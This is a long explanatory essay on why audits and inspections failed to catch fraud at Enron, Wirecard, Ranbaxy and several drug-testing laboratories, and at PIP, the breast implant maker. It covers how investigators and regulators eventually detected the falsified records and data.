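In August 2001 an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Enron asked its regular law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to investigate her warning, and they agreed that the firm would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual deals in detail. The lawyers interviewed mostly senior people at Enron and Andersen. They reported in October that Enron had "generally adhered to" its procedures and that the right officers had approved the deals. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than two months later.

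Many people at Enron did not follow the procedures, but following them might not have been enough. The controls were meant to ensure that Enron got a fair price, and were based on the assumption that its business units wanted to sell for the highest price possible. But the price was usually not the problem. Powers and colleagues doubted whether, in some of these deals, "anything was really being bought or sold". A complete approval sheet could have shown that the price was fair without showing that the sale was real.

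### What Andersen knew

Andersen was Enron's auditor and consultant, and it also did some of the company's internal auditing. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which about $27 million was for consulting. From 1997 to 2001, Andersen earned $5.7 million from work on Fastow's partnerships and on Chewco, a similar partnership run by one of his subordinates. Because Andersen helped design complicated deals, it was auditing accounting it had itself recommended. The chairman of Enron's audit committee thought it was an advantage to have the firm involved in those deals from the start.

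This mattered most for the Raptors, four entities that Enron created in 2000 to protect itself against losses on its investments. If an investment fell in value, a Raptor would owe Enron the difference. Such a promise is only useful if the other party has money of its own, but the Raptors would have paid mainly with Enron's shares. When the investments and the share price fell together, two of the Raptors could not pay what they owed.

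Until then, the Raptors let Enron offset its losses on paper. Enron reported $1.5 billion in pre-tax earnings from the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001, excluding a charge for closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million. Andersen advised Enron on the Raptors at every stage and billed about $1.3 million for the work. Powers and colleagues said there was "no question" that Andersen's accountants were in a position to understand all the critical features.

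Internal documents show that Andersen gave Enron its "maximum" risk rating in 1999 and 2000, partly because of "form over substance transactions". David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, wrote in his notes for a February 1999 meeting with Enron's audit committee that Andersen was "on board" with a list of accounting practices but that many of them "push limits". Another Andersen partner confirmed through his lawyer that Duncan had told the committee this, but the committee's chairman did not remember hearing the phrase.

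On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from the partnerships and how much their deals contributed to Enron's income. They decided to keep Enron because Andersen seemed to have "the appropriate people and processes in place" to manage the risk. They also reportedly agreed to suggest that Enron set up a special committee to review whether the partnership deals were fair, or introduce other safeguards such as competitive bidding.

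A week later, Duncan and a colleague who had also been at the meeting met the audit committee. The minutes contain no such suggestion, and none of the committee members whom Powers and colleagues interviewed remembered one. Duncan told the committee that Andersen had found no material weaknesses and that its opinion on Enron's internal controls would be "unqualified", meaning without reservations. Enron's annual report for 2000 then included Andersen's opinion that management was justified in describing the controls as adequate. In March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from his role overseeing the work.

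Andersen rejected the board committee's criticism. One of its managing partners called the report "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's leadership, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andersen (2002) also pointed out that the directors had waived Enron's ethics rules for Fastow, and that an auditor only gives an opinion on accounts the company has prepared.

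The committee was not fully independent. One of its three members, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee when it approved the partnerships, though he took no part in judging the board. But the evidence that Andersen knew about the risks comes largely from Andersen's own files, and Andersen advised Enron's management as it prepared the accounts.

The bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, Neal Batson, who had no connection with the board. In *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner*, Batson (2003) concluded that there was enough evidence for a court to find Andersen negligent. He thought a court could also find that Andersen had helped Enron's officers breach their duties to the company. He added that Andersen could argue that the officers' wrongdoing counted as Enron's own, which might bar or reduce Enron's claims.

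A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had nearly ceased to exist, and it did not recover. Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and barred auditors from providing many consulting services to the companies they audit.

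### Did Andersen rely on Enron's controls?

It is difficult to say how far Andersen cut back its direct checks because Enron's controls seemed sound, a practice called control reliance. Powers and colleagues saw only some of Andersen's working papers and could not interview its staff, because the firm did not allow it. They could not determine why Andersen had failed to notice that people were ignoring the controls.

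Enron's directors allowed the deals to go ahead because officers would approve each one. They also relied on Andersen, the company's auditor, and the minutes of an October 1999 meeting list its review among the reasons for accepting LJM2. Andersen told the directors that the controls were sound. The directors were therefore relying on the auditor to confirm safeguards that included its own review.

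If Andersen had tested the controls properly, it would probably have found the missing signatures and the negotiators who reported to Fastow. This might have exposed the conflict of interest earlier. But Andersen did not need those tests to judge the Raptors. It already knew that they would pay Enron with Enron's own shares, and it still approved them.

### Wirecard's business with partners

When someone pays by card on a website, one company passes on the payment data. Another company, called the *acquirer*, collects the money from the card network and passes it to the merchant, minus a fee. The acquirer also holds back some of the money in case the merchant fails to deliver and customers want refunds. Wirecard performed both functions for many merchants, using a bank it owned as the acquirer.

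Wirecard said it sent other merchants to partner companies, mainly Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in the Philippines and Senjo in Singapore. Some of these merchants sold pornography or gambling, and Wirecard risked losing its Visa licence if it handled too many of them. Others were in places where its bank had no licence. In this *third-party acquiring* business, the partners were supposed to process the payments and give Wirecard a share of the fees.

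Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* is the most detailed public account of how EY audited Wirecard. A team led by the accountant Martin Wambach wrote it for a German parliamentary inquiry in 2021. The team had about a month, read EY's files on EY's laptops, and treated any step missing from the files as not taken. It did not judge whether the audits as a whole were proper.

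According to the Wambach report, the partner business could produce large profits in the accounts but very little cash. In an example from EY's papers, merchants paid fees of 5 and the partner kept 2 to cover its costs. Wirecard recorded revenue of 5, a cost of 2 and a claim of 3 against the partner. The 2 never passed through Wirecard, and entries of this kind made up about 27% of its revenue in 2015.

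Under the contracts, the partner had to pay Wirecard the remaining 3 within six to nine months. In practice, Wirecard agreed to let the partners hold much of it as security, because Wirecard had promised to cover losses on the merchants' business, for example if customers demanded refunds on annual subscriptions. As the business grew, the partners could require more security, so as long as it grew quickly, they would pay Wirecard little or nothing.

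A company may have legitimate reasons for such an arrangement, but it is very hard to audit from the company's books. An auditor can normally check reported sales by seeing whether the customers paid. Here the business model involved no such payments, so an invented business would have left much the same evidence as a real one.

### What EY accepted as evidence

EY had studied the partner business closely, and on 3 March 2016 it completed a memo explaining why Wirecard could count the full fees as its own revenue. Specialists and partners at EY approved the memo over the next few days. The internal review therefore took place, but its reliability depended on the evidence behind the memo.

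One of EY's two main reasons was that Wirecard, not the partner, had economic control over the merchants. As evidence, EY asked Wirecard to confirm this understanding in writing. Wirecard's chief financial officer, Burkhard Ley, and its head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, signed the confirmation. EY also questioned the partners during visits.

Rödl & Partner looked in EY's files for documents showing that the arrangement worked in practice and found none. The files contained no contracts between the partners and the merchants, or between the partners and their banks. Wirecard had no contracts of its own with these merchants and said it did not want any, to protect its reputation. The files also contained no emails or other records of the services that Wirecard supposedly provided to them.

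EY had the contracts between Wirecard and its partners and noted that all three were identical, but the parties did not follow them. The contracts set a payment deadline and required any side agreement to be in writing, but the practice of keeping the fees as security was apparently informal. EY accepted this practice based partly on risk summaries from the partners, which Wirecard supplied, and on a conversation with Al Alam's managers during a visit in March 2015.

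The partners had no duty to keep the money they owed Wirecard in separate accounts. According to EY's memo, Wirecard's management asked the partners in regular meetings whether they had spent it, but kept no formal record of those meetings. Wirecard also kept an "ear to the market" for bad news about the partners. EY described these limited controls in its file, but an auditor cannot test undocumented conversations.

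EY also recorded in its papers for each year from 2015 to 2018, in the same sentence each time, that Wirecard's management had identified no risk of having to cover losses.

The Wambach report has a separate chapter on the partners' own internal controls. EY regarded the partners as contractors to which Wirecard had outsourced payment processing. The partners' systems therefore produced the figures that Wirecard put in its accounts, and Wirecard's controls could at best compare those figures with other information from the same partners. Under auditing standards, the auditor in this situation can obtain an independent report on the contractor's controls or test them on site. Talking to the contractor's managers provides much weaker evidence, especially if they may be part of a fraud.

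### The missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard later reported that a trustee held much of the security money in bank accounts on its behalf. For several years, the trustee was Citadelle, a small firm in Singapore, and the accounts were supposedly at the Singaporean bank OCBC. In late 2019, Wirecard changed trustees and said the money was now at two banks in the Philippines, BDO and BPI.

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had gone more than three years without asking OCBC directly to confirm the balances, relying instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Prosecutors in Singapore later charged Citadelle's director with falsifying letters that said the firm held money for Wirecard.

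The doubts became serious in October 2019, when the *Financial Times* published documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious. Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business's revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed. The partners had not cooperated fully, and Wirecard had supplied some documents late or not at all. KPMG also lacked the bank records it needed to trace payments into the trustee accounts.

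KPMG examined much the same years as EY, but it did not accept the available documents as proof that the money existed. It did not say that the money was missing, however, and Wirecard presented the result as favourable.

On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY, which was then auditing the 2019 accounts, had not obtained enough evidence for €1.9 billion in the trustee accounts, about a quarter of the company's total assets, and that there were signs of false confirmations. BDO and BPI said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents were forgeries. On 22 June Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

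A direct request to OCBC would therefore probably have exposed the problem years earlier. The bank would have reported no such balance, unless someone had forged its reply as well, which is harder but not impossible. Both Philippine banks found that junior employees had apparently helped produce the false papers. An auditor who contacts a bank through a branch employee suggested by the trustee may get a false answer, so it matters that the auditor finds the bank's address independently.

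### EY's defence and the regulator's decision

EY said in June 2020 that it had been the victim of "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" in which several parties in different countries had created false documents to deceive it. It argued that even thorough audits may fail to uncover such a conspiracy. It also pointed out that its own work on the 2019 accounts had exposed the false confirmations.

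This defence has some force, because auditors are not expected to be experts in forgery, and the people who should have given EY independent information may have been working together. If the same people are behind the statements from Wirecard, a partner and a trustee, an auditor who compares them will find that they agree.

But auditors ask the bank because such collusion is possible. EY's success in 2020 also weakens its argument about earlier years, because an ordinary check, not a new technique, exposed the fraud. The defence better explains why the documents were convincing than why EY did not look beyond them.

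Germany's audit regulator, the Abschlussprüferaufsichtsstelle (APAS), decided in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in auditing Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The €500,000 fine was very small for a firm of EY's size, so the ban probably mattered more to it.

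One of EY's main working papers on Wirecard's partner business was explicitly about direct tests of the figures. The problem was that those tests used evidence from Wirecard, the partners and the trustee, all of whom had an interest in the result. EY also relied on controls, in that it accepted Wirecard's informal supervision of its partners as a safeguard, but "control reliance" is a poor description of what went wrong. Replacing tests of controls with tests of figures does not make the check direct if the same people supply the documents.

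The main failure at Wirecard was that the records were false. Enron's records were often incomplete and occasionally false, but Andersen had many true facts that should have alarmed it.

### Where the law stands

Thousands of Wirecard shareholders have sought damages from EY. In February 2025, Bavaria's highest regional court ruled that the investors' collective test case could not decide the claims against the firm. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since upheld that decision, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026), published on 29 October. Shareholders would have to pursue their claims individually, which makes it harder to recover their losses from EY. The ruling is not a finding that EY's audits were adequate.

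Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, went on trial in Munich in December 2022 with two other managers, including von Erffa, the head of accounting who had signed EY's confirmation in 2016. dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* (2026) reports that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027. Prosecutors say the partner business was invented. Braun denies the charges and maintains that the business was real and that others diverted the proceeds. Whichever version is true, EY would have learned something important by asking the bank for the balance.

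## How did generic drugs win approval on invented test data?

EY could have checked Wirecard's cash by writing to a bank, but a regulator reviewing a generic drug (a cheaper copy of a brand-name medicine) usually has no third party to ask. The evidence comes from tests that the company ran itself or paid a laboratory to run, and the most direct check would be to repeat them.

In 2013 the US arm of the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and to giving the FDA false dates for some of its tests. A former employee went further and accused the company of inventing test data. Regulators in Europe and the United States have since rejected the work of several laboratories that test generics for many companies.

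### What a generic maker must show

A company that copies an existing drug does not normally repeat the clinical trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. It can rely on those trials if its product contains the same active substance and the body absorbs that substance equally well, a property called *bioequivalence*. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Assessment report* (2024) on one discredited laboratory, a copy may cause more side effects if it delivers too much of the substance and may fail to work if it delivers too little.

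In a typical study, volunteers take the generic on one occasion and the brand-name drug on another. A laboratory measures the drug's concentration in their blood at set times and plots it as a curve. It then calculates the ratio of generic to brand for the peak concentration and for the area under the curve, which represents total exposure. Regulators normally want the 90% confidence interval for each ratio to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

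A drug's maker must also show that the drug will stay within its specification until the expiry date. The maker keeps samples in a *stability chamber*, which holds them at a set temperature and humidity, and tests them at intervals such as three, six and nine months.

The maker supplies almost all of this data to the regulator. The journalist Katherine Eban investigated Ranbaxy for *Fortune*, using more than 1,000 confidential company documents. Her article *Dirty medicine* (2013) quotes Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generics office for ten years: "We depend on that information to be truthful."

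The FDA had already had one warning in the late 1980s, when investigators caught several generic companies fabricating data and bribing FDA officials. According to Eban, the agency then required makers to produce three large trial batches, undergo an inspection and have an independent company run the bioequivalence tests.

Companies also had a strong reason to hurry. The first to challenge a brand's patent successfully could get six months as the only generic seller, charging up to 80% of the brand's price. Once other generics arrived, that fell to about 5%. Ranbaxy later sold $600 million worth of its copy of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, during its six months of exclusivity.

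### The internal review at Ranbaxy

Most of what the public knows about events inside Ranbaxy comes from Eban's documents and interviews, and from the former employee, Dinesh Thakur. The company declined to give Eban interviews.

In 2004 the World Health Organization (WHO) inspected Vimta, a laboratory that had tested AIDS drugs for Ranbaxy, and found identical results for different patients. According to a book extract published by Scroll.in, there was also too little documentation to be sure that patients had taken the medicine. Vimta told Katherine Eban, who wrote the book, that it had carried out the studies as required and had not known that Ranbaxy would submit them outside India.

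That August, Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Thakur to find out how widespread the problem was. Thakur's team compared the company's data with its claims to regulators, one region at a time, and had preliminary findings within ten days. In Brazil, for instance, Ranbaxy had won approval for 163 products since 2000 but had fully and accurately tested only eight.

In late 2004, Kumar told a committee of the board that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had "elements of data that were fabricated to support business needs". He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators. He resigned within two days and later said the board and senior management had not supported him. Thakur left in April 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August.

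Eban's account describes several kinds of fabrication:

- In some countries, Ranbaxy had not tested its drugs at all and had made up the results.
- It submitted genuine results that belonged to a different product or a different market.
- It tested small development batches, which were easier to control, and presented them as the larger batches that the FDA required.
- It sometimes tested the brand-name drug in place of its own, which was almost certain to show bioequivalence.
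- Staff backdated a written procedure and left it overnight in a "steam room" to make the paper look old.

Kathy Spreen, an American executive at Ranbaxy, became suspicious because the blood concentration curves for two of the company's drugs almost exactly matched those of the brand-name versions. Even two batches of the same drug from one factory differ slightly. She repeatedly asked her colleagues in India for the underlying data but never received it.

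Malvinder Singh, who became chief executive in 2006, denied any impropriety through a spokesperson, and a former regulatory official rejected Thakur's claim that managers already knew about the missing data. But written evidence also supports the case. In one 2005 email, copied to the chief executive at the time, the head of stability testing at the Dewas plant wrote about a group of high-priority drugs: "Data is not available for any of the products."

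### What inspectors saw

FDA inspectors visited another Ranbaxy plant, Paonta Sahib, and passed it in December 2004, only weeks after Kumar spoke to the board.

FDA inspectors returned in February 2006 with Thakur's information. He had told the agency that staff fabricated documents overnight during inspections, so an internal memo recommended collecting papers on the day inspectors asked for them. But the FDA gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, which was standard for foreign plants before the agency tried unannounced inspections in India. Thakur warned in January that senior managers were camped at the plants to produce paperwork.

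Despite the preparations, the inspectors found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that a written procedure allowed them to do so. Stability chambers were full of stray samples, with no logbooks to identify them or show when they had gone in. The FDA also tested Sotret, Ranbaxy's version of an acne drug, and found that it degraded long before its expiry date. Ranbaxy replied that it had never thrown away or ignored any data and that the FDA's test method was inaccurate.

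The two visits to the same plant suggest that inside information matters a great deal. The comparison is imperfect, though, because between the visits Ranbaxy moved production of its drugs for the United States from Dewas to Paonta Sahib.

The FDA's response took years:

1. In June 2006 it stopped considering new applications for drugs made at Paonta Sahib. It continued to approve Ranbaxy drugs from other sites.
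2. In September 2008 it issued an import alert that blocked 30 products from Paonta Sahib and Dewas. It had approved 11 of them after Thakur first made contact. It did not recall the same drugs from American pharmacies.
3. In February 2009 it applied its Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib. From then on, Ranbaxy had to prove that its data from the plant were truthful before the FDA would approve a drug made there.
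4. In January 2012 Ranbaxy agreed to a court order that kept both plants' drugs out of the United States until the plants met the manufacturing rules. It also had to audit its pending applications and withdraw any that contained false statements of material fact.

The FDA judged data integrity plant by plant. In November 2011 it approved Ranbaxy's generic Lipitor because the company had moved planned production from India to an American factory that was not under investigation. The FDA was treating false data as a problem of particular sites, although Kumar's presentation had described a company-wide practice.

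### What Ranbaxy admitted

Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies on 13 May 2013. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Prosecutors charged no executives.

In an agreed statement of facts, Ranbaxy admitted to less than it had been accused of. *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, by Florence, Luce and colleagues, separates the admissions from the accusations, and Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* gives more detail on the admissions.

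| Subject | What Ranbaxy admitted | What Thakur alleged or Eban reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stability tests | It tested four antibiotics weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It ran some tests on the same day, or within a few days, that should have been months apart. | For some products it had no stability data and invented the results. |
| Bioequivalence studies | No admission. | It submitted applications with missing or falsified data, and used brand-name drugs as stand-ins. |
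| Batches that failed tests | It sold a batch of Sotret for 13 months after the batch failed a test. It was also late in reporting failures of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug. | It knowingly sold substandard drugs around the world. |
| Knowledge of the problems | Consultants it had hired told it about violations in 2003 and 2005. | Senior managers knew of the fabrication and approved it. |

The false dates undermined the evidence for the drugs' shelf lives. Testing a batch three times on one day shows how the drug behaves at only one age. Ranbaxy also admitted refrigerating samples for unknown periods before testing them. According to Florence and colleagues, the refrigerator was at 4°C, and most drugs degrade more slowly at that temperature than under the specified conditions.

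The civil settlement ended Thakur's lawsuit without establishing that his other claims were true. He received about $48.6 million from the settlement, so he had a financial interest in the result, although he had contacted the FDA almost two years before filing the suit.

Ranbaxy has admitted to a false record. Its internal papers support the wider claim that it made up whole sets of results, but no court has ruled on that claim. The consultants found the faults in the process before the FDA did and reported them to Ranbaxy, which continued to sell the drugs.

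### Falsified studies at contract laboratories

Requiring an independent company to run bioequivalence tests left the conflict of interest in place, because the drugmaker chooses and pays the laboratory, much as Enron chose and paid Andersen. The requirement also meant that one dishonest laboratory could undermine the evidence for hundreds of products.

French inspectors found falsified electrocardiograms (heart recordings) in all nine trials they examined at GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad. At least ten employees had taken part, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA opens investigation into India's GVK Bio over ECG falsifications* (2014). The practice appeared to have lasted at least five years, according to the European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences*. In 2015 the agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines. About 300 others stayed on the market because their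 makers had adequate data from elsewhere.

GVK called the decision "highly disproportional". In Fierce Biotech's *GVK BIO's Response*, the company quotes the French agency as accepting that the recordings were not essential to showing bioequivalence, since they only tracked the volunteers' health. GVK was right that a copied heart recording does not make a blood measurement wrong. But the EMA could no longer trust the site's other work, because so many employees had copied recordings for so long. This seems a reasonable inference, although it also discredited any studies that GVK had conducted honestly.

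Spanish inspectors examined Synapse Labs in Pune remotely in 2020 and 2022. In more than 20 studies from 2013 to 2018, they found pairs of volunteers with overlapping curves for drug concentrations in their blood, as would be expected if someone had copied one person's results and entered them under another's name. The inspectors also found that the laboratory's computer systems could not ensure that its data were sound. Synapse acknowledged most of the findings and could not rule out deliberate misrepresentation.

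The companies that sold the drugs offered several defences, which the EMA rejected:

- *Several European authorities, the FDA and the UK regulator had inspected Synapse and found that it complied with the rules.* The EMA replied that such problems are difficult or impossible to detect in an inspection.
- *The volunteers were of the same race and related to one another, so their bodies might process a drug similarly.* The EMA said that this could not produce exactly the same blood levels over time.
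- *Software designed to find copied curves had found them in only two of the studies the companies checked.* The EMA said that a failure of the laboratory's whole quality system left other kinds of error possible.
- *Patients had not reported unusual problems.* The EMA doubted that the systems for reporting side effects would pick up a drug that was not bioequivalent.

The software result is the best of these arguments because it concerns the particular studies behind particular drugs. It could not prevent the suspensions, because the companies had to show that their data were reliable and the EMA did not have to show that each study was false. According to EMA's *Synapse*, the agency recommended the suspensions in December 2023 and confirmed them in March 2024, and the European Commission made them binding that May. National authorities could delay a suspension for up to two years if patients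 had no good alternative.

Synapse was one of five Indian laboratories whose studies the FDA rejected between 2016 and 2025, according to the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*. Ke Ren, a deputy division director at the FDA, also lists a US laboratory, Cetero Research in Houston, in *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (2026). The FDA raised concerns about Cetero in 2011.

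The most recent of the five is Raptim Research in Navi Mumbai, which ran tests that measure how much of a drug passes through pieces of donated human skin. In a letter to its owner, the FDA (2025) concluded that the firm had created falsified data. Skin from donors in different studies, for different drug companies, gave nearly identical absorption curves. The measurements at each point usually differed by less than 20%, and often by less than 10%. When Raptim measured the same sample twice, its own rules treated a difference below 20% as confirmation. Yet pieces of skin from a single donor, which should be more alike than skin from two strangers, gave widely varying curves.

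Raptim denied reusing samples and hired an outside auditor, who found no evidence of reuse in the records. The FDA was not persuaded, writing that it would not expect study records to document the steps taken to falsify data. It rejected all of Raptim's laboratory tests on skin and similar material. It did not reject the firm's studies on human volunteers, but said it remained concerned about their reliability.

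### Were the drugs defective?

The false data left regulators without good evidence that the drugs were bioequivalent, but it did not prove that the drugs were bad. The EMA found no evidence of harm or lack of effectiveness in either the GVK or the Synapse case. Some drugs Synapse had tested, including several versions of the diabetes drug sitagliptin, kept their approvals because their makers supplied adequate data from other sources.

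The absence of reported harm is weak reassurance because doctors may not attribute harm to the drug, as the EMA pointed out when the drug companies relied on that absence. If an epilepsy drug delivers slightly too little of its active substance and a patient has another seizure, the doctor may well blame the illness.

There is some evidence of real defects. Ranbaxy admitted that batches of Sotret and gabapentin had failed tests, although CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* notes that the federal allegations did not claim that the drugs had harmed anyone. Ren describes some generics that passed bioequivalence studies at an unnamed laboratory but failed studies with more volunteers at another. A truly equivalent drug is normally more likely to pass a larger study, so these failures suggest that some of the products differed from the brand.

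### How inspectors look for false data

A summary report on a bioequivalence study contains the final blood measurements, the ratios and a conclusion. If someone has invented the measurements competently, the report will look like an honest one. The report may also omit failed tests. Suppose a batch has a 30% chance of passing a test on any attempt. A laboratory that runs the test five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance of at least one pass, and can leave the failures out of its report. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance".

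To detect it, an inspector has to examine the data behind the report. Laboratory instruments usually store their readings in electronic files, and the software can keep an *audit trail*, a time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted each result. The inspector can compare the number of tests in the files with the number in the report and ask about any difference. Repeating a test is sometimes legitimate, for example after an instrument fault. But at Raptim, the FDA found that staff had rejected valid results after running the test again, contrary to the firm's own practice. Inspectors had raised similar concerns there in 2019.

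In April 2024 draft guidance on bioequivalence data, which Ren summarises, the FDA asks that every record be attributable to a person, legible, made at the time of the work, original and accurate. The dates on Ranbaxy's antibiotic records would have been enough to fail this standard.

Reviewers can also find suspicious patterns without an inspection. According to Ren, they use software to search for curves that match too closely, look for figures that differ between reports on the same study, and compare the results with other laboratories' studies of the same drug. If something looks wrong, they ask the applicant to explain it or request an inspection.

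In one of Ren's cases, a laboratory tested two groups of volunteers a week apart. The generic's peak concentration was 2.86 times the brand's in the first group and 0.32 times in the second. A drug is very unlikely to change that much in a week, so the reviewers suspected that someone had swapped volunteers' generic or brand samples between the groups during dosing, collection or analysis. Inspectors then found a laboratory notebook listing pairs of volunteers whose concentration curves were nearly identical. The applicant offered to repeat the study elsewhere but did not explain the difference.

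Few forgers keep such a notebook, and the statistical checks work best against careless forgers. The software may miss copied curves if someone adds a little random variation to each one. In August 2026 India gave its licensing authorities the power to bar firms that submit fabricated data, as reported in IANS's *Centre introduces stricter penalties for fake data in drug applications* (2026). Harsher penalties might deter some companies, but they apply only after someone detects the fabrication.

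Testing the brand-name drug in place of the generic, as Ranbaxy allegedly did, is especially hard to detect from records, because the volunteers, blood samples, instrument files and audit trail would all be genuine. Only the identity of the tablets would be false. To detect the swap, an inspector would have to analyse tablets left over from the study, or repeat the study with generic tablets bought from a pharmacy.

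## What happens when a certifier is asked to check only the quality system?

The certifier of breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) mainly audited the company's *quality system*, meaning its written procedures for designing, making and checking the product. European law at the time did not require the certifier to buy implants on the market and analyse them, as a regulator can do with a generic drug it doubts. PIP passed these audits for more than a decade, and for much of that time it filled most of its silicone implants with an unapproved gel that it mixed from industrial ingredients.

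### The certifier's task

A medical device sold in the European Union must carry a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets EU safety requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a *notified body* must first certify the manufacturer's work. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to do this. The EU AI Act gives notified bodies a similar role for some AI systems. A manufacturer can hire a notified body from any EU country, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

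TÜV certified PIP's quality system in 1997. The law required TÜV to inspect the factory, but also to presume that a quality system was adequate if it followed the relevant European standards. TÜV then had to return periodically to check that PIP was still applying the system.

In September 2003 the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class. TÜV now had to examine the *design file* as well as the quality system. PIP described the implant, its materials and how it was made in this file, so the additional evidence was more paperwork from PIP.

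The design file specified a medical gel from the American company NuSil. TÜV certified the design on 15 March 2004, but PIP bought none of that gel that year.

### How PIP got through its audits

The French health products agency, then called Afssaps, later established that the implants contained a mixture of at least 90% inert silicone oil, a second oil, and a small amount of a product that the electronics industry uses to protect components (*Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities*, 2012). PIP had no written procedure for making the gel, and the gel's properties varied widely between batches.

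PIP's batch records nevertheless named the NuSil gel. The criminal investigation found that PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computerised purchasing records, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The investigation also found that employees took steps to hide the gel, but only once they knew an audit was coming.

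According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Afssaps lists 13 audits over a longer period, from October 1996 to January 2010. None of them led TÜV to refuse or withdraw a certificate.

PIP did leave one set of records intact, those of its NuSil gel purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004. That year PIP made about 20,000 implants of the type that was supposed to contain the gel. An auditor could have found this discrepancy without opening an implant.

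Afssaps had once tested the product itself. In June 2001 it inspected the factory and found a batch in which PIP had mixed the two components of the NuSil gel in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP recalled the batch. Afssaps also asked PIP to send it five implants, and the agency's laboratory concluded that they contained only NuSil gel.

That result is hard to interpret because nobody is sure when the substitution began. If it began in October 2002, as the criminal investigation concluded, the test was right but soon out of date. But PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told investigators that he had "always used" PIP's own gel in the smooth and textured implants. If that is true, the five implants PIP supplied were not typical of its production.

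Afssaps did not inspect PIP again until 2010. It had five to nine inspectors for all medical devices, and several thousand companies to oversee. It left the regular checks to TÜV and did not receive TÜV's audit reports.

### How the French regulator found the gel

French surgeons sent Afssaps 8 reports of problems with PIP's silicone implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. Many of the reports were about ruptures. One surgeon emailed the agency in November 2008 about the quality of some implants, wrote again eleven months later, and got an answer in March 2010.

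The reports greatly understated the problem. Health professionals had reported 78 ruptures by the end of 2009, but they later reported another 85 that had happened by then.

In November 2009 an expert adviser passed Afssaps a tip-off, with photographs of containers of raw material that had not come from NuSil. Afssaps questioned PIP, which attributed the extra ruptures to higher sales and supplied documents that mentioned only NuSil gel. Some of the information did not match, so Afssaps decided to inspect the factory. Meanwhile TÜV carried out its last audit from 25 to 27 January 2010 and found the quality system compliant.

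Afssaps gave PIP five days' notice of its inspection because the inspection unit did not yet suspect fraud. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that the inspectors noticed six discarded containers of industrial silicone at the site. An inspector had received a photograph of the containers the day before the inspection began. The inspectors uncovered the fraud on 17 March, the second day of the visit. Afssaps suspended sales of the implants on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day. French courts later convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

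As at Ranbaxy, inspectors succeeded after an insider had revealed what to look for. Afssaps doubted that a surprise visit alone would have exposed such a well-organised fraud. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence concluded that it necessarily would have, because employees hid the gel only when they expected auditors. The court's evidence is good, but "necessarily" seems too strong. Auditors who arrived unannounced and spent the day reading batch records could still have missed the gel. Afssaps, however, had a reason to play down the value of a surprise visit, because it had not made one for nine years.

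### How many women were affected?

PIP sold almost a million of the implants between 2001 and 2010, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. About 30,000 women in France received them, and more than 18,000 of those women had them removed. PIP exported to 71 countries. Most cosmetic patients receive two implants, so probably hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP's.

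The implants were defective, although they did not all fail. The shells of the textured ones broke before stretching as far as the standard required, and tests suggested that the gel could irritate tissue. Experts found no higher risk of cancer than with other brands. In a survey of surgeons who had re-examined their patients, the share of ruptured implants ranged from 0.4% to 11%.

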